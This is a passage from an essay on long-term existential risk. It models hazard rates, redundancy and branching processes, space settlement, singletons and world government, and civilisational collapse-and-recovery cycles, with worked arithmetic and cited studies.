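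Thorstad's main objection is that the dangers pessimists worry about most, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology rather than from consumption. Both sectors in the model also use technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) lists asteroid deflection, which NASA's DART mission has demonstrated, among the investments that lower the hazard. Thorstad had earlier used deflection as an example of the danger. Leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose research into it because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Thorstad adds that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and the optimal spending in the model may never happen.

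Growth can also raise the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy run by advanced AI in which nobody reduces the existential risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. In another, the hazard rises towards a ceiling and stays near it. In both versions, the sum of the hazard over unlimited time is infinite.

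These objections show that nobody has established a steep drop in risk, but they don't rule one out, and even a small chance of one changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the path on which a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160*v*, and a 99% chance to permanent risk at 20%. The expected gain from the cut is then about 1.7*v*, seventeen times the gain in the Simple Model. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance, so the case for acting depends on a probability that is very hard to defend.

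### Competition and late lessons

The lethal reality hypothesis is the much bleaker view that extinction is the default fate of any civilisation, whatever technologies it invents. Suppose everyone knows that a disaster will kill all humans in 200 years unless they prevent it at a high but affordable cost. Countries that pay have less to spend on growth and weapons now, while countries that don't pay benefit equally. If the countries that pay start with half of the world economy but grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, their share falls to about 27% after a century and about 12% by the time the disaster arrives, when countries that won't pay hold most of the world's wealth.

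One argument that a civilisation's risk may not keep falling is that it can't learn from the disasters that would end it. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and usually survivable, so those with better defences left more descendants. But a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, and people who prepare for very rare disasters get no reward for doing so. People would learn the right habits only from frequent, fairly mild disasters, and those habits may not work against a new kind of threat. Greater intelligence doesn't help much on this view, because the people who neglect the danger become cleverer too.

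Nearly every goal requires staying alive, which is a reason to expect sufficiently intelligent agents to protect their civilisation whatever else they want. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this and still argue that such intelligence comes too late, because a civilisation has to become that wise before it becomes powerful enough to destroy itself. People who understand a danger may also leave others to deal with it.

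But groups also compete with each other. A tribe whose members wreck it for private gain tends to lose to one that prevents this, and societies can copy a successful neighbour or learn from a ruined one without being ruined themselves. This explains well how people learnt to manage local dangers, but it is a weaker explanation for global ones. An asteroid defence also protects the countries that refused to pay for it, so those that paid gain no advantage, and if the defence fails, no society is left to learn from the failure.

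Near misses can partly make up for this. A country that prepares for pandemics does better in ordinary outbreaks, and the same laboratories and habits would help in a much worse one. Some preparations also have commercial uses and may pay for themselves. Learning is harder when nobody can trace the harm to its source. A government may never find out who released a pathogen, whereas members of a tribe usually know who has cheated.

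The whole world has also acted together at times. Countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, even though CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly and for everyone, which is the sort of problem that competing countries are supposed to neglect. The solution was fairly cheap, so this is better evidence that countries will cooperate when the cost is low than that they would keep paying a high cost for centuries. It still shows that the world isn't purely competitive. A treaty that makes everyone pay also removes the disadvantage in the example above, for as long as the treaty holds.

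I think a larger gap in the hypothesis is that underspending on safety more obviously affects how high the hazard is than how it changes over time.

If competition only made the world spend too little on safety, so that every hazard was ten times higher, a finite sum of hazards over time would be ten times larger but still finite. The end becomes certain only if neglect keeps getting worse, or at least keeps pace with every improvement in safety. The shrinking share of the countries that pay for safety is a reason to expect this, but only if those countries grow more slowly for ever and no treaty, dominant power or useful spin-off closes the gap.

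### Evidence of a fast enough fall

However long a civilisation has survived, its age alone can't show that its hazards have a finite sum. By the 10% standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, surviving for *t* years rules out constant hazard rates above about 2.3/*t*. That limit falls as the years pass, but a hazard that fell in step with it would still have an infinite sum.

A falling death rate among many civilisations would also be ambiguous, because the rate can fall as the fragile ones die out, even if none of the survivors becomes safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem with software agents, which seem less likely to fail the longer they have been working on a task. The risk may fall as each task goes on, or the agents may have failed the harder tasks early. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by running the same task repeatedly,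 but they cannot do this with a civilisation.

Evidence from past societies gives little support to the idea that civilisations become safer as they age. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, finds that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE became more likely to end as they aged. *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, an undated draft, reports a 2011 analysis by Samuel Arbesman in which the lifetimes of empires fit a constant risk of ending. The two findings conflict, and both concern local endings that other people survived, so they are weak evidence about human extinction.

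Even good measurements would take a long time to show whether a civilisation's risk is falling fast enough for its sum over unlimited time to be finite. A hazard that starts at 1% and halves every century has a finite sum, while one equal to 1% divided by the number of the century does not. Both are 0.5% in the second century, and by the fourth they are 0.125% and 0.25%, a difference far too small for anyone to detect with present methods. Yet a civilisation with the second hazard would have an even chance of lasting about 10³⁰ centuries, so for most practical purposes the total risk over a very long but finite period matters more than whether the sum is finite.

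Better evidence would have to come from the causes of the danger. For known threats, these include events that come before a catastrophe, such as false nuclear alarms and pathogen escapes from laboratories. Records should show that the frequency of these events, and the chance that any one of them gets out of control, both keep falling by a steady proportion. It would also help to know why the improvement should continue, for example because an institution keeps paying for safety when its rivals don't.

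New threats are harder to judge because no record covers them. If every century brings one new technology with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the hazard never drops below 1% per century, however well people manage the old ones. If there are only thirty such technologies to discover, their combined risk is about 26%, and then that source of danger ends. Anyone who claims a civilisation can become safe for good therefore needs a reason to think that dangerous discoveries will run out, or that each will add sufficiently less risk than the one before.

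## Counting independent copies and different strategies

A danger ends a civilisation only if it reaches all of it, so spreading out can lower the hazard even though nobody can list every danger in advance. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works out what this can achieve for anything people might want to preserve, from a species to the files on a hard drive. It compares having many copies with having a single system that is clever enough to avoid destruction.

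### One more copy every year

Suppose that someone keeps data on a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year. The owner uses two drives in the second year, three in the third and so on, and replaces any that have failed as long as at least one still works. The data disappear only if every drive fails in the same year. If the drives fail independently, the chance of that is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the data last for ever with probability

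(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) … ≈ 0.289.

The yearly hazards add up to a finite sum, 1, so the data have about a 29% chance of lasting for ever, even though each drive has a 50% chance of failing each year. Most of the danger comes early, and data that survive the first nine years have a 99.8% chance of never disappearing. If the owner stops at ten drives, the hazard stays at 1 in 1,024 a year and the data are certain to be lost eventually, after about a thousand years on average.

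Eubanks measures the total danger in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would give the same chance of survival as the whole infinite future. It equals the logarithm of the chance of lasting for ever divided by the logarithm of the chance of surviving the first year. For the growing set of drives it is 1.79, so keeping the data for ever is about as risky as leaving them on one drive for 21 months. A civilisation whose 1% hazard halves every century has about two centuries at risk. If the hazards have an infinite sum, the years at risk are infinite too.

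### Why the copies should differ

Identical copies may share a weakness and fail together. Eubanks illustrates the value of variety with a survival game. Each turn is life-giving, lethal or neutral, and the player must decide whether to take part before finding out which. Taking part in a life-giving turn adds one unit to the player's lifespan, and taking part in a lethal one ends the game. The player can sit out any number of turns but gains nothing from them. To win, it must build up an unlimited lifespan.

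A player can win by understanding only part of its environment. If even-numbered and prime-numbered turns give life and all the others kill, a player that takes part only on even turns wins without knowing what a prime is.

In a harder environment, odd turns give life and even turns kill, except that every odd multiple of 999 is lethal too. A player that has learnt only the odd-even rule does well for 998 turns and dies on the next. Suppose a thousand players each sit out a random 1% of the odd turns. About ten of them will miss turn 999, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. The survivors then have almost 2,000 turns to multiply before the next lethal odd turn, 2,997. The population can survive even though none of its members knows about the exception and each one kills about 99% of them.

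A single system can't learn this way, because a fatal mistake ends it. It has to observe from safety and look for wider patterns that would warn it of exceptions. Someone who knows only that day follows night, for example, won't expect an eclipse. Eubanks thinks this strategy can work, but that many varied copies are more robust.

The single system must also predict its own behaviour. To last indefinitely, it will have to replace its parts and rewrite its own rules, and one of those changes might remove the rule against self-destruction. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks infers that no general method can tell whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. He suggests multiplying its chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω, which nobody can compute, is roughly the probability that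 a randomly chosen program stops.

This factor is hard to justify, because a carefully designed system is not a random program. Turing's result also leaves open whether a particular program is safe, as Eubanks acknowledges. A cautious system could make only the changes it can prove harmless, though it would miss some useful ones.

### When one event reaches every copy

A *common shock* is one event that destroys every copy, settlement or group at once. If its chance stays constant, the end is certain however many copies there are, as it is with any constant hazard.

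The table shows how quickly extra copies stop helping. Each settlement independently has a 10% chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace lost settlements before the next century begins.

| Settlements | Mean lifetime with no common shock | With a common shock of 0.1% a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 centuries | 9.9 centuries |
| 2 | 100 | 91 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 909 |
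| 5 | 100,000 | 990 |
| 10 | 10 billion | just under 1,000 |

With the common shock, no number of settlements can raise the mean lifetime above 1,000 centuries. A civilisation with four settlements would gain about 80 centuries by adding a fifth, but about 760 by halving the probability of the common shock. To have any chance of lasting for ever, it has to make that probability fall fast enough for its sum over all centuries to be finite. That may be possible for a war or a flaw in software that every settlement uses, but it may be impossible for vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light.

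### Settlements that found settlements

The owner of the hard drives adds copies on a fixed schedule, whereas a settlement has to survive long enough to found another. Mathematicians study populations like these settlements with *branching processes*, in which each member leaves a random number of successors. Francis Galton and Henry Watson introduced the simplest kind in the 1870s to study whether family names die out. *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct* (Jagers and Zuyev, 2020) recalls that Galton and Watson thought all surnames must disappear, and that they found this unsurprising because "a surname lost can never be recovered". Their reasoning is the argument about absorbing states applied to families, and its conclusion is wrong for families that grow fast enough.

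Suppose that each settlement eventually ends, and that before it does so it founds two successors with probability 75% and none with probability 25%. Let *q* be the chance that the whole line started by one settlement dies out. Either the settlement has no successors, or it has two and both of their lines die out, so

*q* = 0.25 + 0.75*q*².

The solutions are 1/3 and 1. The correct one is 1/3, because the chance that the line has died out is 25% after one generation, 29.7% after two and 31.6% after three, and it approaches one third without passing it. So the line has a two-thirds chance of lasting for ever, although every settlement in it is temporary. If four settlements start independent lines, the chance that all four die out is about 1.2%.

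When the number of successors varies, a line can last forever only if its members have more than one successor on average. If two successors and none are equally likely, the average is exactly one and the line is certain to die out. If the chance of two successors is 51% and the chance of none is 49%, the line still has about a 96% chance of dying out.

Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, note that a population with no environmental limits either dies out or grows exponentially. It can't stay around the same size for ever, except in artificial cases such as one in which every member always has exactly one child.

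Real habitats have limits. Jagers and Zuyev prove that a population in a limited habitat is certain to die out if it meets two conditions. First, whenever the population is at or above some size *K*, called the carrying capacity, it doesn't grow on average, although it may exceed *K* for a while. Second, the chance that the next change is the death of a single member never falls below some fixed positive number ε.

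The proof uses the fact that a population that doesn't grow on average above *K* must keep returning below *K*. Each time it does, it has at most *K* − 1 members, and the chance that they all die before any birth is at least ε to the power *K* − 1. If *K* is 10 and ε is a quarter, that is about 1 in 262,000. A population that never died out would face this chance infinitely often, so with probability one it eventually dies out.

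The theorem assumes that births and deaths keep happening, and it counts these events rather than years. If every settlement's hazard fell fast enough, the settlements might stop dying, and a civilisation of fixed size could last for ever. Jagers and Zuyev also point out that extinction is no longer certain if the last member's chance of dying next shrinks quickly enough over time.

Even when extinction is certain, it may take an extremely long time. Hamza and his co-authors find that a population which survives its early years grows fairly quickly to near its carrying capacity, *K*, and stays there for a time that increases exponentially with *K*. In one of their examples, each member of a population at its carrying capacity is equally likely to split in two or to die childless. If there are 100 members, the chance that all die childless in the same generation is about 1 in 10³⁰. A decline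 over several generations is somewhat more likely, but the wait for extinction is still extremely long.

### Shared bad years

That enormous wait depends on the members dying independently. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) compares this case with one in which all members share the same good and bad years. In Lande's model, a population grows at a steady average rate until it reaches its carrying capacity, while chance events push its size up and down.

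Independent births and deaths average out in a large population, so the mean time to extinction rises almost exponentially with *K*. It rises only as a power of *K* when bad years are shared, because they hurt everyone at once. The table uses Lande's formulas for a population that grows by 10% a year on average. The variance is 1 for individual reproduction (middle column) and 0.1 for the shared growth rate (last column).

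| Carrying capacity | Mean lifetime with independent births and deaths | With shared good and bad years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 200 million years | about 1,900 years |
| 200 | about 5 × 10¹⁶ years | about 3,900 years |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁸⁵ years | about 20,000 years |

On these assumptions, a million individuals who share good and bad years would last about 20 million years on average, a tenth as long as a hundred individuals whose fates are independent.

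Lande finds a similar pattern for catastrophes that each kill a fixed fraction of the population. Suppose each one kills 86% and the population grows by 2% a year in between. For large populations, doubling the carrying capacity then more than doubles the population's mean lifetime if the catastrophes are more than about 320 years apart on average. Some ecologists had thought that size gave much less protection. However, these catastrophes always leave survivors, and a larger population is no safer against one that kills everybody.

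A large starting size also does little to protect a population that is shrinking in the long run. One that shrinks by 1% a year falls from a million to its last member in about 1,400 years, and starting with a billion adds only about 700 more. Large swings can cause such a decline even when average growth is positive. A population that alternates between growing by 60% one year and shrinking by 50% the next has average growth of 5% a year, yet it loses a fifth of its members every two years.

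### Settling space

A settlement on another planet would escape an asteroid impact or a pandemic on Earth, and one around another star might escape a war throughout the solar system. This is the main survival argument for settling space, but distance alone doesn't make a settlement independent. Suppose Earth has a 1% chance of ruin in a century, and a colony that relies on Earth for spare parts would survive that ruin only one time in ten. The chance of losing both worlds this way is still 0.9%. The colony would add much more safety once it could make everything it needs.

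Settlements may also bring new dangers. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because the technology for moving around the solar system can also be used as a weapon. He favours a system in which states restrain one another's most destructive weapons. According to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler 2025), he expects such a system to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Earth would no longer be the only one if there were independent settlements.

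The philosopher Émile Torres makes a related argument about much more distant settlements. Their inhabitants would diverge in biology, culture and aims, and no common government could keep the peace across such distances. Each settlement would then have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first.

But distance would also protect settlements. If two of them are a hundred light years apart, an attack takes at least a century to arrive, and the attacker can't know what its target will have become by then. Any other settlements that survive may retaliate. Who is right therefore depends on whether weapons that can reach every settlement develop faster than settlements spread.

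This means that extra copies can shorten the group's survival. Suppose the local risk stays at 10%, as in the earlier table, but the fixed common shock is replaced by a 1-in-10,000 chance per century that any given settlement starts something that destroys them all. Four settlements then last longest, at 2,000 centuries on average. Ten last about 1,000 centuries, and a hundred last about 100, no longer than two settlements that pose no such danger to each other.

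A civilisation that keeps spreading must therefore make each settlement safer for the rest. If the number of settlements grows by half in every generation, as it does on average in the branching example, the total danger shrinks only when each settlement's chance of destroying everyone falls by more than a third per generation.

Self-copying probes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Eubanks remarks that a civilisation that sends them out has to decide how much to let them change, since probes that can't change may fail in unexpected conditions, while those that can may evolve into rivals and come back.

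### One power or many

A single authority over all settlements could stop them from destroying one another. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its existence and supremacy. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and people could still pursue very different aims within it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

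A singleton could prevent arms races and a scramble for resources in space. Jebari and Adler make a similar case for a "world system of governance", which might be a single state or a close union of many. They expect it to reduce wars between great powers and the careless weapons programmes that these powers run when they feel threatened. The Soviet Union, for example, accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Thorstad doubted that unity would reduce the risk enough, but Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from ending rivalry between states, whatever each government cares about. They claim only that their system would make the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, easier to survive, so permanent safety would need a further argument.

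The drawback of a singleton, Bostrom writes, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a country ruins itself today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these remedies is available. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce this danger, but this would work only if the central power couldn't ruin all of them at once.

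A singleton prevents wars between settlements, but its own failure would affect all of them at once. In the example with four settlements, the chance that one of them destroys the rest is about 0.04% a century. A singleton that ended this danger would lengthen their mean lifetime from 2,000 to 5,000 centuries if its own chance of destroying everything were 0.01% a century, but shorten it to about 900 if that chance were 0.1%. With a hundred settlements, the danger from other settlements would be about 1% a century, so even the riskier singleton would lengthen the mean lifetime. The case for a singleton therefore grows with the number of powers that could each destroy everyone, and is weakest where weapons have a short range.

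The economist Robin Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias), he says that one using today's forms of government would probably not last long, because they seem to work worse at larger scales. He is more worried about a competent world government with bad goals. It might use *futarchy*, his proposal for letting betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed aims. If its aim were to preserve itself while keeping people content, it might block every rival and let humanity gradually die out in comfort.

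A discussion on Overcoming Bias compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To have even odds of living 83 years, that person would need a monthly risk below about 0.07%. One reader applies an ordinary suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 people a year to a world government and calculates that it would have a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

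Another reader objects that governments don't flip at random between extremes, and that elections and other delays mean a destructive mood has to last for years before it can take over. This is a good reason to expect a lower rate than an individual's, but the rate would also have to keep falling for the government to last indefinitely. Others reply that war is the main cause of mass destruction and that a world government would reduce it.

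Competition may also help to end bad regimes. Econlib (2005) argues that a totalitarian state needs loyal successors to last, but that while freer rivals exist, it must either expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. On this view, movement towards world government is the great political danger, because it would remove the rivals.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an arrangement between a single power and many separate ones. In its far future, a vast number of planets trade with each other and belong to layers of democratic federations. The wider a federation is, the less it demands of its members, and a wide federation's basic rules might cover little more than keeping the peace. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracies have coped with earlier upheavals by finding solutions that nobody could have planned, such as the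 welfare state after industrialisation. That record is encouraging about mistakes a society can survive and correct, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons that could destroy every planet in the federation.

Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether even a singleton could prevent every threat to itself, as Bostrom's definition seems to require. It defines a *universal inevitable threat* as one that eventually eliminates any possible agent whatever that agent does, although the agent may be able to delay it. Candidates include the end of the universe and the loss of some resource that every agent needs. If any of them is real, no singleton has the full power Bostrom describes. This is no reason to prefer many powers to one, however, because a singleton could still stop wars between its members, and the same threat would eventually destroy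 a federation of a million worlds.

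## Modelling civilisations that collapse and recover

A civilisation may also collapse and then recover. Some people expect this cycle to repeat for ever. Bostrom thought it would probably end, and a Markov chain with four states shows the conditions under which it would last.

In this model, a technological civilisation may collapse, become extinct or become secure, and a collapsed one may recover or become extinct. Extinction and security are both absorbing states, which a civilisation can never leave, so "secure" means perfectly safe. The table gives illustrative chances for a single century.

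| State now | Technological next | Collapsed next | Extinct next | Secure next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technological | 93.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Collapsed | 10% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

Centuries in which nothing changes don't affect where a civilisation ends up, so we can ignore them and consider only changes of state. A technological civilisation has a 6.5% chance of changing state in any century. When it does, it becomes secure with probability 1/6.5, or 2/13, and collapses with probability 5/6.5, or 10/13. A collapsed civilisation has a 10.5% chance of changing state per century, and when it does, it recovers with probability 20/21.

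Let *s* be the chance that a technological civilisation ends up secure. Either it becomes secure at its first move, or it collapses, recovers and is back where it started, so

*s* = 2/13 + (10/13 × 20/21)*s*.

The product in brackets, 200/273 or about 73%, is the chance of completing one cycle. Solving for *s* gives 42/73, or about 58%. The same method gives 31/73, or about 42%, for extinction. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of cycling for ever is zero. About 4% of civilisations complete ten cycles, and 0.2% complete twenty. On average a civilisation collapses about three times and reaches its final state after 8,500 years.

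If security is impossible and the technological civilisation carries on in those cases, extinction becomes certain. It takes 20,000 years on average, because the hazard is 0.5% a century in both remaining states.

For a civilisation to cycle for ever, its chances of extinction and of reaching security must both shrink towards zero. If both chances halved after every complete cycle, while collapse and recovery stayed as likely as before, about 52% of civilisations would cycle for ever. Anyone who predicts endless cycling therefore has to explain why civilisations would become ever less likely either to go extinct or to reach security.

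In this model, collapse lowers the share of civilisations that end up secure by only 9 percentage points, from 67% to 58%. The chance of recovery has a much larger effect. If it is 1% a century instead of 10%, the share falls from 58% to 32%.

### When a state falls

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. Medical researchers use this method to study how the risk of death changes with age. The team found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons for the rise.

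Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that, across 324 states, the risk of collapse rose with age and then levelled off, which is why some states last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years. The finding for states differs from Arbesman's finding of a constant risk, which rested on only 42 empires. It also counts against a hypothesis, described in *Theories and Models*, that human institutions become more robust the longer they survive.

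These findings are about states, though, and a state often ends without a civilisation collapsing. The main dataset behind the study, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an ending, as well as a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. It leaves out the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Minoan Crete because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, describes a stricter version that counts only a loss of independence lasting more than 25 years, but even this would include a conquest that left every town and farm working.

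A famous lament describes the destruction of the Akkadian Empire in the ancient Near East, but Kemp points out in *The rewards of ruin* that people went on living in its capital and new kings later ruled there. Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of a BBC article by Kemp, gives Mycenaean Greece as a case of real collapse, with a lasting loss of government, writing and monumental building and a fall in population. Even in such collapses, many communities survived and some prospered.

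Mistaking the end of a state for a global collapse changes the model's results substantially. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports the same study of states under a headline about civilisations. An average lifespan of 200 years at constant risk means a 39% chance of ending per century. Using that figure as the chance of global collapse would lower the share of civilisations that end up secure from 58% to 30%.

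States have existed for about 5,000 years, and every collapse in that time was local. If the world had faced a 5% chance of global collapse each century, it would have had only about an 8% chance of avoiding one for all fifty centuries. So 5% is probably too high an estimate for the premodern world, whose societies were too loosely connected to collapse together, but it may not be too high today. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) cites the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as examples of how shocks spread through a more connected world.

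### How well populations have recovered

Nobody has seen a global civilisation recover, so the 10% chance of recovery is even harder to check. The nearest evidence comes from regional populations. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They identified 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years, when the index was well below the growth they expected.

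Riris and colleagues score each recovery by comparing the shortfall at the end of the downturn with the shortfall at its worst. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The median was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78% of what was lost. But 86% of downturns ended with the index still below its starting level, and another downturn often interrupted the recovery.

They also found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better afterwards. They suggest that people learnt from hard times and passed on what worked. If so, later recoveries might be easier than earlier ones. But the way they measure frequency weakens this evidence. They divide a downturn's place in its region's sequence by its length, so a region's tenth downturn counts as twice as frequent if it lasted 50 years rather than 100. Short downturns have less time to become deep,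 which could produce part of the pattern without any learning.

Other evidence suggests that populations can also recover more slowly from shocks such as droughts just before they collapse. Kemp's article describes this in two groups, the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. The slowdown is a warning sign within one cycle, and doesn't show that the next society will find it harder to rebuild. Resilience reports it as recovery becoming slower from one cycle to the next, which would be a much stronger finding.

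Successive cycles may also differ because they start with different numbers of people. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model of Old World states. In the model, small independent states that start with few people on large agricultural plains collapse after about 500 years, when they run out of positions for their growing elites. The states that follow start with more people, so they reach that point sooner and last only about 200 years.

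All this evidence is about farming or foraging societies, many of which had neighbours who could trade with them or resettle their land. A world that had lost its industry would have no such neighbours and would have to rebuild with whatever resources the previous civilisation had left behind.

### Recovery without the risk of failure

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis use a model centred on resources to simulate ten possible futures for our civilisation over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. Every year an active civilisation improves its technology by a fixed amount and uses up part of a resource stock. It collapses if the stock runs out or if a random disaster strikes. After a pause of up to about a century, it starts again with a fixed share of its original stock.

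Their main measure is the *duty cycle*, the share of the time that a civilisation is technologically active. In the four-state model it averages about 68% before extinction or security. In their ten scenarios it ranges from 38% to 100%:

| Scenario | Duty cycle | Average number of collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | 100% | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 91% | about 1.5 |
| Ouroboros | 87% | about 2 |
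| Restoration | 57% | about 7.5 |
| Living with the Land | 38% | about 6.6 |

Seven of the ten scenarios collapse in every run, and an eighth, Transhumanism, collapses in about a third of runs. The researchers chose the recovery values to fit each scenario's story, so these results are not forecasts. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because they use up no resources and face no random disasters.

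Simple arithmetic reproduces some of the results. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. This cycle of 100 dormant years and 24 active years repeats, so by year 1,000 it has been active for 384 years, or 38% of the time.

The rate at which a civilisation uses resources and the share it recovers after a collapse are the most influential settings in every scenario except the Sword of Damocles, where random disasters matter most. These results partly reflect the ranges tested, since the rate of use varied 25-fold and the recovered share only eightfold. The share of technology that survives a collapse makes almost no difference, but only because technology doesn't affect resources, disasters or recovery in the model. In reality, a society that kept more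 of its knowledge would probably rebuild faster.

Recovery in this model is also automatic. A civilisation can't die out, and each restart is as good as the last. Ouroboros, for example, starts with 800 units, uses 1.3 a year and gets back 35% of the original stock at each restart. If the simulation never stopped, it would go on alternating between about 215 active years and 70 dormant ones for ever. If each restart instead recovered 35% of what the *previous* civilisation had started with, the active periods would last about 615 years, 215, 75 and so on, and would total less than 950 years, however long the future was.

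### Whether each restart is as good as the last

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on this question. In its simplest model, as in the four-state model, all civilisations at the same level of technology have the same chances. In a second model, the chances depend on how many civilisations have fallen before. The first civilisation to rebuild might still have some coal, but fossil fuels would be too scarce to be useful to later ones. After two or three restarts, the world might run out of accessible phosphorus, which farmers need for fertiliser.

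*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) revises the simplest model by treating future civilisations as different from ours. They would lack nearly all the fossil fuels we started with and would have to survive their own crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they would have at least one catastrophe to learn from. Running short of phosphorus may be less of a problem than it seems, because using it only moves the atoms to places where they are harder to collect, and a later civilisation might recover them.

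The next table shows the effect of these possibilities in the four-state model. In each row, one chance changes with every restart and the others stay the same. The last column gives the percentage of a civilisation's chance of ending up secure that a first collapse removes. Extinction would score 100%.

| What changes | End up secure | End up extinct | Harm of a first collapse, relative to extinction |
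| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58% | 42% | 5% |
| The chance of recovery halves after each collapse | 44% | 56% | 15% |
| Only two recoveries are possible | 35% | 65% | 27% |
| The chance of becoming secure halves with each restart | 26% | 74% | 47% |
| The chance of becoming secure doubles with each restart | 76% | 24% | slightly beneficial |

If nothing changes from one civilisation to the next, preventing extinction is about twenty times as important as preventing a collapse. If each new civilisation is half as likely per century to become secure, preventing extinction is only about twice as important. This supports the series' claim that a catastrophe with survivors could be nearly as bad as extinction, but only if later civilisations have much worse prospects. People recover just as easily after each collapse in the second case, so to show that a collapse is much less bad than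 extinction, we would need to show both that people would rebuild and that they would then have a good chance of becoming secure.

Depletion also affects how best to prepare. If resources allow only a few more attempts, saving fuel and minerals for later civilisations may do more good than helping the next one rebuild quickly. A nuclear war that burned those resources would then be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left them intact. Even a setback without a collapse would harm humanity's long-term prospects. In one of the series' examples, an economic depression delays progress by ten years while the risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The delay lowers the chance of reaching other planets before such a catastrophe by about 2%. If a catastrophe would cut humanity's long-term chances by a fifth, the depression reduces the value of the future by about 0.4%.

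A long gap between civilisations could partly offset depletion. After 10,000 years, forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere, while a new civilisation that arose after 500 years would inherit more of the damage. In the four-state model, a civilisation stays collapsed for about 950 years on average before it recovers or dies out, which would be long enough for forests to regrow but far too short for new coal to form.

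## Checking whether energy and physics allow unlimited time

A civilisation that ran short of coal or phosphorus could look for more on other planets. But it would have nowhere to look if the whole universe ran short of *free energy*, the energy that can still do work such as driving an engine or repairing a cell. Arguments that this must happen rest on *entropy*, a measure of how many arrangements of a system's smallest parts look the same from outside. The second law of thermodynamics is that the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

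People draw two arguments from this law. The *rarity argument* is that working states are so rare among all possible states that anything that works will drift into a state that doesn't. The *fuel argument* is that repairs can hold off this drift, but only until the free energy runs out.

### Rare states and repairs

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the second law by counting the ways particles can be arranged. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about 1 in 10³⁰. A gas that starts there spreads out and practically never returns. Very few arrangements of a city's atoms make a working city, so a city might seem bound to fall into disorder too. The lethal reality hypothesis relies partly on this reasoning.

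But a city exchanges energy with its surroundings. Azarian's *Life Need Not Ever End* recounts how the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained in 1944 that a living thing stays ordered by taking in free energy and giving off heat. This lowers the entropy inside it but raises the entropy outside by more.

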